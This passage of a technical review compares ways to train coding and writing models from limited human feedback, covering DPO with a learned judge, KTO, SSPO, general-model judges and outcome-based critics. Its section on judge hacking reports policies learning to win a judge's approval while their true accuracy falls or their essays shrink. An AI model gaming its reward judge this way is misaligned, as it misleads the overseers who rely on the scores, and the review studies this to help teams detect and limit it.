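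Keeping the original reference model throughout prevents this build-up, but new errors can still enter the pairs because the judge still scores kinds of output it has never seen before. Wong and colleagues report a single round of DPO, so they avoided most of this risk, although they plan to keep retraining their models on developer feedback.

### Judges under constant pressure

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied what happens when a policy can keep testing a judge. The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that solved grade-school math problems. Most of the judges had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward.

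Training used GRPO, with 64 new solutions per step and no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. The judges stayed fixed during training. The table shows results for three Qwen judges after 150 steps. Accuracy is the share of 200 held-out problems that the policy solved with greedy decoding. AUC is the probability that the judge initially scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

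| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Judge's approval | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% to 100% | 0.33 to 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 78% to 99% | 0.61 to 0.43 |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 57% to 91% | 0.33 to 0.25 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 69% to 90% | 0.61 to 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.89 | 47% to 58% | 0.33 to 0.33 |
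| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 66% to 78% | 0.61 to 0.61 |

Approval rose in all six cases, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. To check whether the training recipe was the cause, Wang repeated it with true labels as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy's rose by 0.022, which could be chance, so the judge wasn't necessarily the reason that policy made no progress under the best judge. However, the smaller policy did collapse under the weakest judges, which didn't happen with true labels.

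A team that watched only the policy's random samples would have thought it was improving. During training, the accuracy of sampled solutions rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and policy. In the four combinations that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy sampling its usual answer more consistently, without solving more problems by greedy decoding. Training on true labels produced the same early rise.

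The solutions that fooled the judges mostly contained ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. One correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such solutions, 127 went wrong in planning the calculation and 54 in the arithmetic. They were usually shorter than the wrong solutions the judges rejected, so a limit on length wouldn't have caught them.

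More accurate judges were harder to fool. Wang measured the depth of hacking by how much of the room for further mistakes the policy used up:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

Here FPR is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is that share before training. For the smaller policy, $h$ levelled off at 0.98 with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 0.37 with the 7-billion one. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between $h$ and AUC was −0.69, but the interval was wide (−0.94 to −0.14). Judge size alone predicted $h$ poorly, since $h$ reached 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

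Meta's judge may be closer to the weak end of this range. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate its flip rate, 62% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. The true AUC could be higher if noisy thumbs ratings understate the judge's ability. Fine-tuning may not do much to prevent hacking. Wang cites research in which more accurate verifiers could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning, and claims the link with AUC only for judges without special training.

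The finding that judges wrongly approve some outputs carries over to DPO, but the findings on how fast and how far the policy hacks the judge don't. Under the weakest Qwen judge, the smaller policy needed only about 20 steps, or 1,300 scored solutions, to reach $h = 0.5$. Meta's judge scored far more outputs, but the policy wasn't updated during scoring. The study also covers one task, small models and two to four runs per combination, so its figures can't be used to predict how quickly repeated rounds of DPO would damage a large code reviewer.

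### Eighty-nine pairs and shrinking essays

Judge hacking can also appear with fixed pairs. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write more natural-sounding Chinese. The outputs were short essays with problems such as stock phrases, stiff connecting words and repetition.

The first attempts used information about speech. In one, a reward measured how closely the rhythm of a text, read aloud by a speech synthesiser, matched human references. The texts selected with this reward scored better on that measure, but human raters chose them in only 8 of 16 comparisons, and a language-model judge chose them in 9 of 16. Qian concludes that the reward measured a difference that readers don't perceive.

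The study then used the judge's preferences directly. To qualify, the judge had to answer correctly on at least 75% of a set of pairs with known answers, and it got all 16 right. In a pilot, it correctly classified 22 of 24 single texts and all 24 pairs of texts on the same topic. The known answers recorded whether a person or a model had written each text. The calibration therefore used no human preference labels, and a judge that can recognize human writing may still choose poorly between two machine-written essays.

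The policy wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts. Two isolated copies of the judge compared 382 pairs of these essays, with each copy seeing the pair in the opposite order, and agreed on 307. Training used 240 of those pairs and left out 67. The first version of the trained model was trained on only 89 pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, for 300 steps. On eight new prompts, it scored 0.833 against the untrained model, with 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties, counting each tie as half a win.

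The judge that had labelled the policy's training pairs also decided those wins, and people didn't evaluate the trained versions. The 0.833 win rate therefore shows that DPO taught the policy to satisfy that judge. A program's measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, so there was some improvement independent of the judge. The win rate's bootstrap interval runs from 0.708 to 0.938, and the 24 comparisons came from only eight prompts.

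The later versions show what else the judge had taught. Each started again from the same untrained model and drew its pairs from the same pool of essays:

| Version | Training data and method | Median length in characters | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 237 | – |
| 1 | 89 pairs, DPO | 151 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 240 pairs, DPO | 75 | Not tested |
| 3 | 90 pairs of similar length, DPO | 121 | Not tested |
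| 4 | 240 pairs, DPO with a strong SFT term | 173 | Not tested |
| 5 | 240 pairs, DPO with a weak SFT term | 156 | 0.771 |

Version 2 wrote only a quarter of the roughly 300 characters the prompts asked for. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs it labelled consistently, and DPO amplified this preference. Qian treats the collapse in length as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Version 1's essays were already a third shorter than the untrained model's, but brevity alone doesn't explain its success, because its win rate was 0.765 on the 16 comparisons in which the lengths differed by no more than 100 characters.

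Matching the lengths within each pair, as in version 3, didn't solve the problem. Qian suggests that casual writing also tends to be brief, so a policy that learns one picks up the other. Versions 4 and 5 added an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen output. This term rewards the policy for keeping the chosen essay likely, whatever happens to the rejected one. With $w = 0.3$ the model lost the style it had gained, but with $w = 0.1$ it kept most of it. Compared directly with version 1, version 5 scored 0.479, so the judge saw no benefit from the extra pairs.

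The size of the repair is uncertain because the paper reports conflicting median lengths. Its text gives 170, 246 and 213 characters for the last three versions, well above the figures in its table. Version 5 passed a length check at 213 characters that it might have failed at the table's 156.

### One judge with two jobs

Meta uses its judge twice, first to label the preference pairs and then to filter the issues that the trained policy raises before engineers see them. A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the same judge will tend to approve the same bad remark both times.

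An invented example shows how this can hide or even reverse an improvement. Suppose DPO makes the policy's remarks better on the whole, but doubles the number of bad remarks that the judge overrates. Suppose also that the filter passes 20% of good remarks, 80% of overrated bad ones and 5% of other bad ones.

| Out of 100 remarks | Written before DPO | Shown before DPO | Written after DPO | Shown after DPO |
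|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 6 | 35 | 7 |
| Bad, overrated | 10 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Bad, other | 60 | 3 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Share that is good | 30% | 35% | 35% | 28% |

The policy writes more good remarks than before, but engineers see a worse selection. If a different judge filtered the remarks and passed only 5% of the bad ones, the share of good remarks shown would rise from 63% to 68%.

The example also shows why a judge can become less accurate without changing. Before DPO, the filter passes 11 of 70 bad remarks, or 16%. Afterwards it passes about 18 of 65, or 28%, because more of the remaining bad remarks are the kind it overrates. Wang observed a larger shift with real models, where the best judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at the start of training and 47% late in training.

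Meta's judge was trained on reactions to the SFT policy's reviews, and its 62% accuracy was measured on reviews by the same policy. Wong and colleagues don't report its accuracy on issues the policy wrote after DPO. A judge can also be less accurate on examples that weren't used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched the labels for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

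Meta has some protection because the filter uses a different prompt from the one that labelled the pairs, and the hand-written rules can reject mistakes that engineers have already noticed. Engineers' votes from daily use can also reveal new kinds of overrated remark. However, engineers vote only on what the filter lets through, so their votes can't show which good remarks it removes.

### How well do the remedies work?

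Keeping the model closer to the reference model limits the effect of any error, but it also limits useful learning. In the formula for repeated rounds, $\beta$ divides the whole reward, so raising it weakens a correct preference for specific remarks as well as a mistaken one for confident remarks. Rafailov and colleagues found less deterioration when policies stayed closer to the reference model. They also found that the change in an output's probability then depended more on its length, and suggest that a tightly constrained model relies more on simple features.

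Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a high $\beta$ in DPO can backfire during later online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version online against a group of reward models. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence against a higher $\beta$, because three values would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and $\beta$ also changed the KL penalty in the online stage. They attribute the effect to a loss of variety, but that loss was barely visible after DPO. The result doesn't directly apply to a team that stops after DPO, as Meta did.

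The evidence for early stopping is better, since several studies found that quality peaks and then declines. But it is hard to know when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, and Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's loss and its accuracy on pairs had little or no relation to output quality. A validation set labelled by the judge would also contain the judge's errors. The team therefore has to compare checkpoints using developers' verdicts or another measure that doesn't depend on the judge.

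Barla and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They divide the preference pairs into separate subsets, train a policy on each with a modified DPO loss, and favour outputs to which all the policies assign high probability. With two or three policies, performance rose and then levelled off instead of falling. At its best, the method won 76.1% of comparisons against the initial Llama model, while two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation won 70.7% and 69.7%. But generating text requires running several policies, each trained on less data. The method also guards mainly against errors that arise by chance in small samples. If one judge labels every subset and favours confident remarks in all of them, the policies will all learn the same bias.

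A second judge can help detect reward hacking if the team keeps it out of both training and filtering. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong solutions that had fooled the Qwen judges. Solutions found against the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those found against the two larger ones sometimes did, with $h$ between 0.07 and 0.36. A judge from another model family can therefore catch many hacks and still miss some. The three judges in *FinRegQA-EU* came from different families than the policy and still rewarded its unsupported citations. Falling approval from a second judge is a good reason to stop training, but rising approval doesn't prove that developers would approve of the outputs.

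Fresh human labels address the cause because they record how people react to the policy's current outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which retraining reward models on updated human feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

The number of new labels can be small. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), a study of synthetic speech, training on an automatic reward made voices monotonous and left them with a listener rating of 754, against 1,150 for the original model. DPO with 200 human-labelled pairs per round instead gave a rating of 1,097 after one round and a peak of 1,190 after two. That peak was only slightly above the original model's rating, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons, and an automatic transcription test found slightly more pronunciation errors. People labelled the pairs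 directly, so the study doesn't show how well new labels would repair a judge.

The most useful labels for Meta would be developers' reactions to the issues the DPO policy raises, before any are filtered out. With 200 of these labels, an eighth of the original number of critiques, the team could measure the judge's current accuracy to within about seven percentage points and see which bad remarks it now approves.

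## Would the same feedback do more if it were used differently?

Meta's team used its developers' reactions to train a judge. It could instead have trained the policy directly on those reactions, or had the policy label more outputs itself. It could also have prompted a stronger general model to act as judge and kept the reactions to test it. A team that already has a judge can use it to pick the best of several outputs without training the policy. Studies of these options rarely compare two of them on the same feedback, and most use labels that didn't come from developers.

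### Training on the thumbs directly

A thumb attaches to one output, while DPO needs two. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss that works with single outputs. The full name, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, refers to the psychologists behind prospect theory, in which people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. KTO applies this idea to the log ratio $\rho(y)$, which measures how much more likely training has made an output:

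$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta[\rho(y)-z_0]) & \text{if people liked } y \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta[z_0-\rho(y)]) & \text{if they disliked it} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so it measures how far the policy has moved overall. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight liked and disliked outputs respectively, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. Lowering the loss makes liked outputs more likely and disliked ones less likely. If the policy raised the probability of liked outputs crudely, $z_0$ would also rise and cancel the gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the policy to learn what makes an output good.

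KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both constants at 1, every output starts with a weight of 0.025 in the update. Suppose a tester gave a thumbs up to a remark whose log ratio is now 30 below the reference point. Its weight has fallen to 0.0045, whereas DPO would give a pair with the same deficit a weight of 0.095, almost twice its starting value. KTO therefore largely ignores labels that conflict strongly with the policy. This helps if the tester clicked by accident, but KTO can also fail to learn a real but unusual preference.

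A related proof concerns developers who disagree. If 60% of them prefer output A to output B and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO raises the odds of A over B by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ and then stops. If the reference model favoured B by a larger factor, B remains more likely. KTO updates the model towards A, but the proof covers only the direction of the update, not where training ends.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs into single liked and disliked outputs. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, they kept only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers then beat the dataset's own target answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so KTO's lead could be chance, but removing the pairs did not visibly hurt performance.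 On UltraFeedback, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics, compared with 40.0% with DPO. The difference was less than a point on HumanEval, a coding test.

These datasets are far larger than Meta's. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested KTO and DPO on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 pairs or 1,200 single labels. The test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares answers, with win rates corrected for GPT-4-Turbo's preference for long answers. For Llama 3 8B, KTO scored 14.4% and DPO 12.1%. For Mistral 7B, KTO scored 16.4% and DPO 17.0%. KTO therefore seems workable with as many labels as Meta had, although UltraFeedback's AI-generated labels are probably more consistent than developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

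Developers seldom give equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down, and the constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can correct for the imbalance. The researchers recommend keeping the ratio $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of liked and disliked outputs. With 900 thumbs up, 600 thumbs down and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 0.67 and 1. They suggest a ratio below 1 when avoiding bad outputs matters most, which may suit a code reviewer that should make no comment rather than a wrong one.

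For Meta, KTO would also let the policy learn to make fewer documentation remarks if testers dislike most of them, which the same-tag rule prevents. A thumbs down on a documentation remark makes that remark less likely, without needing a better documentation remark to compare it with. However, KTO can't use the testers' written reasons, which a judge can at least partly learn from.

### What a judge adds to 1,600 thumbs

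A judge can label outputs that no developer has seen, including new ones from a later policy. These labels include the judge's errors, so having more of them isn't necessarily better than having the developers' own thumbs ratings.

The earlier measure of information, the number of labels multiplied by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, allows a rough comparison of the thumbs and the judge's labels. For the thumbs, $\varepsilon$ is the share that goes against what most developers think. For the judge, $\varepsilon$ is estimated from its 62% agreement with the thumbs, corrected for the noise in them.

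| Thumbs that match the majority | What 1,600 thumbs are worth | Judge's match with the majority | What 8,400 pairs are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,600 perfect labels | 62% | 940 perfect pairs |
| 83% | 700 | 68% | 2,100 |
| 70% | 260 | 80% | 4,900 |

A pair contains two labelled outputs, so the two routes are about equal in the first row. In the last row, the judge's pairs are worth far more than the thumbs ratings. A judge learns from many people's reactions at once, which can average out individual quirks, and it retains knowledge from its earlier training. It therefore adds more when developers' clicks are noisy.

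The right-hand column is a best case, in which errors are random and the pairs are independent, each with one good and one bad issue. If only half the pairs had one of each, the 940 in the first row would fall to 235. Training on thumbs avoids the judge's errors, but not any peculiar tastes that the testers share.

The team can also decide on the judge and the loss separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO could learn from scores by treating outputs above a threshold as liked and those below as disliked, with more weight on extreme scores. Meta could have used its judge's scores this way, and could have mixed in the real thumbs with more weight. Neither they nor Wong and colleagues compared training on thumbs with training on pairs from a judge trained on those thumbs.

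### Letting the policy spread a few comparisons

Another group of methods starts from a few labelled pairs and has the policy itself extend them to unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues call their version Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO). It needs a small set of preference pairs and a large pool of single responses, such as existing SFT data. Training repeats these steps:

1. **Score the labelled responses.** The reward is the response's average log probability per token under the current policy, multiplied by a constant. SSPO needs neither a judge nor a reference model.
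2. **Set a threshold.** A program estimates how the rewards of chosen and rejected responses are distributed, then finds the cut-off that would misclassify the fewest.
3. **Label the pool.** Responses above the threshold become "winning" and those below it "losing". These are pseudo-labels, because no person has checked them.
4. **Train on both sets.** The loss is $\gamma' R_L + (1-\gamma')R_U$, where $R_L$ is the loss on the labelled pairs and $R_U$ the loss on the pool.

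The weight $\gamma'$ starts at 1 and shrinks until it equals the labelled pairs' share of the data. With 611 pairs and a pool of 20,786 responses, it can fall to 3%. The pseudo-labels can therefore have more influence than the real preferences later in training, but not at the start.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward threshold will, with high probability, separate every winning response from every losing one. For a 95% guarantee with 611 pairs, the two groups' average rewards would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. In the earlier illustration of Meta's judge, good and bad issues were only 0.6 standard deviations apart. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

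The SSPO paper's main claim is that SSPO with 1% of UltraFeedback beats other methods with 10%. For Mistral 7B, SSPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% with 1% of the pairs, compared with 19.1% for the best other method with 10%. The claim fails for Llama 3 8B, where SSPO scored 14.8% with 1% and KTO scored 16.7% with 10%. When both methods used 1% of the pairs, SSPO led KTO on Llama by 0.4 points.

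Even the strong Mistral result may have little to do with the spread of preferences. SSPO trained on 20,786 responses that DPO and KTO did not receive. In one example, the SSPO model's instructions for sewing on a button followed the structure of a detailed answer in the pool. Training the model simply to imitate good answers could have the same effect.

A toy experiment supports the same conclusion. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, and the researchers swapped the labels on half the pairs, which left them with almost no usable information. SSPO still chose correctly 75.7% of the time with 10 such pairs, but only 56.3% of the time with 100. Since the labels held so little information, much of the preference must have come from the unlabelled data or the starting model.

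Spread Preference Annotation, a 2024 method by Kim and colleagues, goes further by having the policy generate new data. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the policy first learns from a few labelled pairs, then repeatedly labels its own outputs and trains on them. In principle, a DPO-trained policy can do this without a judge because its log ratio $\rho(y)$ already acts as a reward. In Lee and colleagues' tests with 1% of UltraFeedback, the method scored 18.2% for Mistral and 13.4% for Llama, each a little over a point above DPO. They warn that repeated self-labelling takes a lot of computation and can amplify errors.

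All these results come from chat models trained mainly on AI-labelled preferences, with another language model grading the answers. Lee and colleagues also tested medical and business questions, but not developers' opinions. A reward based on the policy's own probabilities looks risky for code review. The policy can easily predict a stock remark about a missing docstring, so the remark could pass the threshold even though developers are tired of reading it.

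Meta also lacked the comparisons that SSPO starts from, but SSPO's threshold depends only on the separate reward distributions of good and bad outputs, which thumbs ratings could supply. A team could easily test this by checking whether the policy's average log probability is higher for issues with a thumbs up. If it isn't, SSPO has no reliable signal to extend to unlabeled outputs.

### Prompting a stronger general model

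A team can also skip training a judge and prompt the strongest general model its licences allow. It then needs developers' labels only to test the judge and improve the prompt.

This approach predates Meta's system. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) collected four responses to each of 10,000 programming instructions from a pool of 14 language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each response from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities, such as readability or efficiency, and gave a reason. They then trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on the high- and low-rated responses with SFT and DPO, using a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

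When GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the models' answers, the trained model beat every larger open model in the comparison, including one with 34 billion parameters. When GPT-4-Turbo graded them, the effects of training were smaller, though the trained model still beat the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama. Part of the first result is therefore probably due to biases specific to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also labelled the training data. The trained model also solved more problems on two tests that run the code, so at least some of the improvement doesn't depend on a judge.

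The readability criteria focus on comments and documentation, which shows how a general judge can miss what developers want. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 5 points to a program with comprehensive comments and 2 to one whose code it judged clear but whose comments it judged too brief. Meta's testers complained about a reviewer that focused too much on docstrings. Writing code and reviewing it are different tasks, but a policy trained on such ratings could easily learn to emphasize documentation more than its users want.

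A trained judge can still be better than a strong general one. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* compared its 32-billion-parameter judge, RISE, with GPT-4o. For each prompt, the judge ran a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the same policy, and the two best and two worst became DPO pairs.

RISE's pairs led to the higher overall score on AlignBench, but nearly all of the difference came from questions with a definite answer:

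| Pairs labelled by | Reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.20 | 7.61 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 |
| RISE | 7.60 | 7.97 |

(The published table labels its first column as the overall average, but the numbers add up only if that column holds the reasoning scores.) On language questions, which cover tasks such as writing, the trained judge added just 0.02 points. GPT-4o also graded these answers, and it might have favoured the policy trained on its own labels. Even so, there is no evidence in the table that training the judge helped much where answers are a matter of taste.

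RISE also needed about 40,000 training examples. Most were built from existing datasets in which the better answer was already known, and GPT-4o wrote many of the judgements RISE learned from. Its success therefore doesn't show that a judge trained on 1,600 developer critiques would beat a strong general model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer general models may be harder to beat.

The earlier comparisons don't show whether a general judge would predict developers' reactions to code better than a trained one, so a team would have to test both on the same reactions. If the general judge does as well, the team can skip training a judge and use most of the reactions it has collected for other purposes, such as choosing examples for the prompt.

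### Using a judge to choose between outputs

A judge can also improve what users see without changing the policy, by choosing among several outputs the policy writes. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes work on this for code generation, where a model often solves a problem in one of five attempts but not in the first. A good judge can find the successful attempt without a test suite.

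Even a weak judge can help with selection. Under the earlier assumptions about Meta's judge, if half the issues are good, the highest-scored of ten is good about 72% of the time. The gain is immediate, but the team must generate ten outputs each time instead of doing the extra computation once, during training. Like filtering, selection can't produce a remark the policy never makes, and it favours whatever the judge overrates.

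The most detailed test with real developers comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a "critic", a judge that outputs numbers instead of written critiques. They split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished.

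The team had two kinds of outcome label. The first, available for 9,750 segments (6%), was whether the developers merged the pull request (a proposed set of code changes) containing the agent's work. The second, available for 5,349 segments (4%), was code survival, the share of lines from a segment's commits that remained in the final merged change. After setting aside a test set, the team had 4,266 survival labels to train on, less than three times the number of critiques Meta had.

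To learn from the other segments, the team defined 24 behavioural labels. Thirteen cover the agent's mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, including its tone and any request to undo the work, and two cover technical failures. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment without seeing the outcome. The team then trained the critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to predict both the labels and the outcome. The critic therefore learned from developers' reactions through the outcomes and through o3's interpretation of their follow-up messages.

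When the critic was trained only on benchmark tasks, where tests determine success, its AUC was 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for code survival, no better than guessing. A judge that learns to predict test results may therefore be no use for predicting what code developers keep.

Real-world training data raised the AUC, but the behavioural labels did not always help:

| Outcome the critic learned | Training labels | AUC on that outcome | Best-of-eight success |
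|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Outcome only | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge | Outcome and behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | Outcome only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival, counting only 100% as success | Outcome and behaviours | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival, counting 50% or more as success | Outcome and behaviours | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival, predicting the exact share | Outcome and behaviours | 0.51 | 45.6% |

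The best AUC, 0.69, is close to the 0.67 that Meta's 62% accuracy would imply under the earlier assumptions. The tasks differ too much to rank the two judges, but predicting developers' reactions seems hard in both. Adding behavioural labels raised the AUC in only one of the four versions that used them, so the 0.69 could be partly due to a lucky choice of settings.

The last column comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every problem four times, and the critic chose one of the eight attempts. The figures cover only the 148 problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed, because the choice makes no difference on the rest. A randomly chosen attempt succeeded 57.9% of the time, and the best critic's choice succeeded 73.8% of the time. This is a gain of 15.9 points on those 148 problems, or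 about 4.7 points across all 500.

Much of that gain may come from telling the two Claude models apart. The critic gained 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus when it chose among four attempts by a single model, but 14.8 when it chose among four from the combined set. The sets of problems differ, so this isn't proof, but a team that generates all its candidates with one policy should expect gains closer to the smaller ones.

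Wang and colleagues also had the critic accept the first attempt that scored above a threshold, and they report a gain of 17.7 points with an average of 1.35 attempts. This gain is hard to interpret because the critic trained without real-world data produced a gain of 12.9 points in the same test, even though its best-of-eight choices were worse than random.

Speed matters more for selection than for labelling. The critic needs about 1 second per segment, while o3 takes 17 seconds to produce the behavioural labels. A team can run the slower model overnight to label DPO pairs, but during selection a developer is waiting for the answer and may find o3 too slow.

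### Merges and surviving code as training data

Outcomes such as merges take no extra effort from developers, so they can be more common than thumbs ratings. OpenHands had a survival label for 4% of segments and a merge label for 6%, whereas the Google developers in the earlier study clicked a thumb on 0.6% of turns.

A merge is a coarse signal because several conversations may contribute to one pull request, and all their segments get the same label. A developer may also rewrite the agent's code before merging it. Labelling by survival credits only the lines that remain, which separates useful work from work that someone later replaced. But it leaves out any segment without a traceable commit, so helpful explanations and abandoned attempts go unlabelled.

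The best-of-eight results favour survival over merges as a training signal, by 6.5 points without behavioural labels and 1.7 with them. Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is better, but they base this on their critics' AUCs, which were 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges. These figures measure different tasks, since one critic predicted survival and the other predicted merges. Without behavioural labels, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64.

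The result most relevant to Meta's method compares the critic's predictions with the outcomes themselves. The team built three training sets of 3,673 segments each and used SFT to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on each set.

| How the team chose the segments | Problems solved out of 500 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 233 | – |
| At random | 231 | −0.4 points |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | +1.2 points |
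| All code survived | 252 | +3.8 points |

Choosing by the observed outcome, whether the code survived, gained 19 problems, about three times the six gained by choosing by the critic's prediction. The gain of six could easily be luck, since it would be statistically significant only if the two models gave different results on no more than nine problems. For the gain of 19, the limit is 94, so that gain is more likely to be real, although the team reports only one training run per set.

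This supports using real outcomes directly when there are enough of them. The critic can score the other 96% of segments, but in this test, selecting from the full dataset didn't make up for the critic's errors. The experiment used SFT on whole segments, so DPO on pairs from the same critic might have turned out differently.

For a code reviewer, the closest equivalent to survival is whether the author changes the lines a comment points to, which ByteDance already tracks. The signal is noisy because an author may change a line for another reason, or agree with a comment but leave the fix for later. It also covers only comments the author saw. Still, a system with thousands of users could collect many more of these outcomes than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and train on them with KTO.

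### Which option suits which team

The number of labels in the table is what the studies used, not a proven minimum.

| Option | Human feedback | Main cost | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO on thumbs | About 1,200 single labels in the smallest test, though AI-generated | One training run | Developers mostly agree, or the team has no good judge |
| SSPO | About 600 pairs, also AI-generated, and 20,000 unlabelled responses | One longer training run | A large pool of good outputs already exists |
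| General model as judge | A few hundred reactions for testing | Tens of thousands of judge calls | Licences allow it and it agrees with developers |
| Trained judge with DPO | About 1,600 critiques at Meta | Two training runs and the scoring | Thumbs are noisy, critiques are specific and general judges do badly |
| Judge for selection | 4,266 survival labels at OpenHands, plus behavioural labels from o3 | Several outputs for every request | Good outputs are common but not reliable |
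| SFT on observed successes | 3,673 segments at OpenHands | Tracking outcomes and one training run | The product records what developers keep |

A team can combine some of these options, for example by training the policy with KTO and filtering its outputs with a judge. If both learned from the same testers, though, neither step corrects the other's bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* also describes feeding a judge's critique back to the model to repair its output, but reports that generic critiques were largely ineffective for improving code.

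For a team in Meta's position, KTO is the obvious baseline because it uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the team already has. A general judge is also quick to test if its licence permits this use. Training a judge is harder to justify until it has beaten both, and none of these studies compared the three on developers' feedback.
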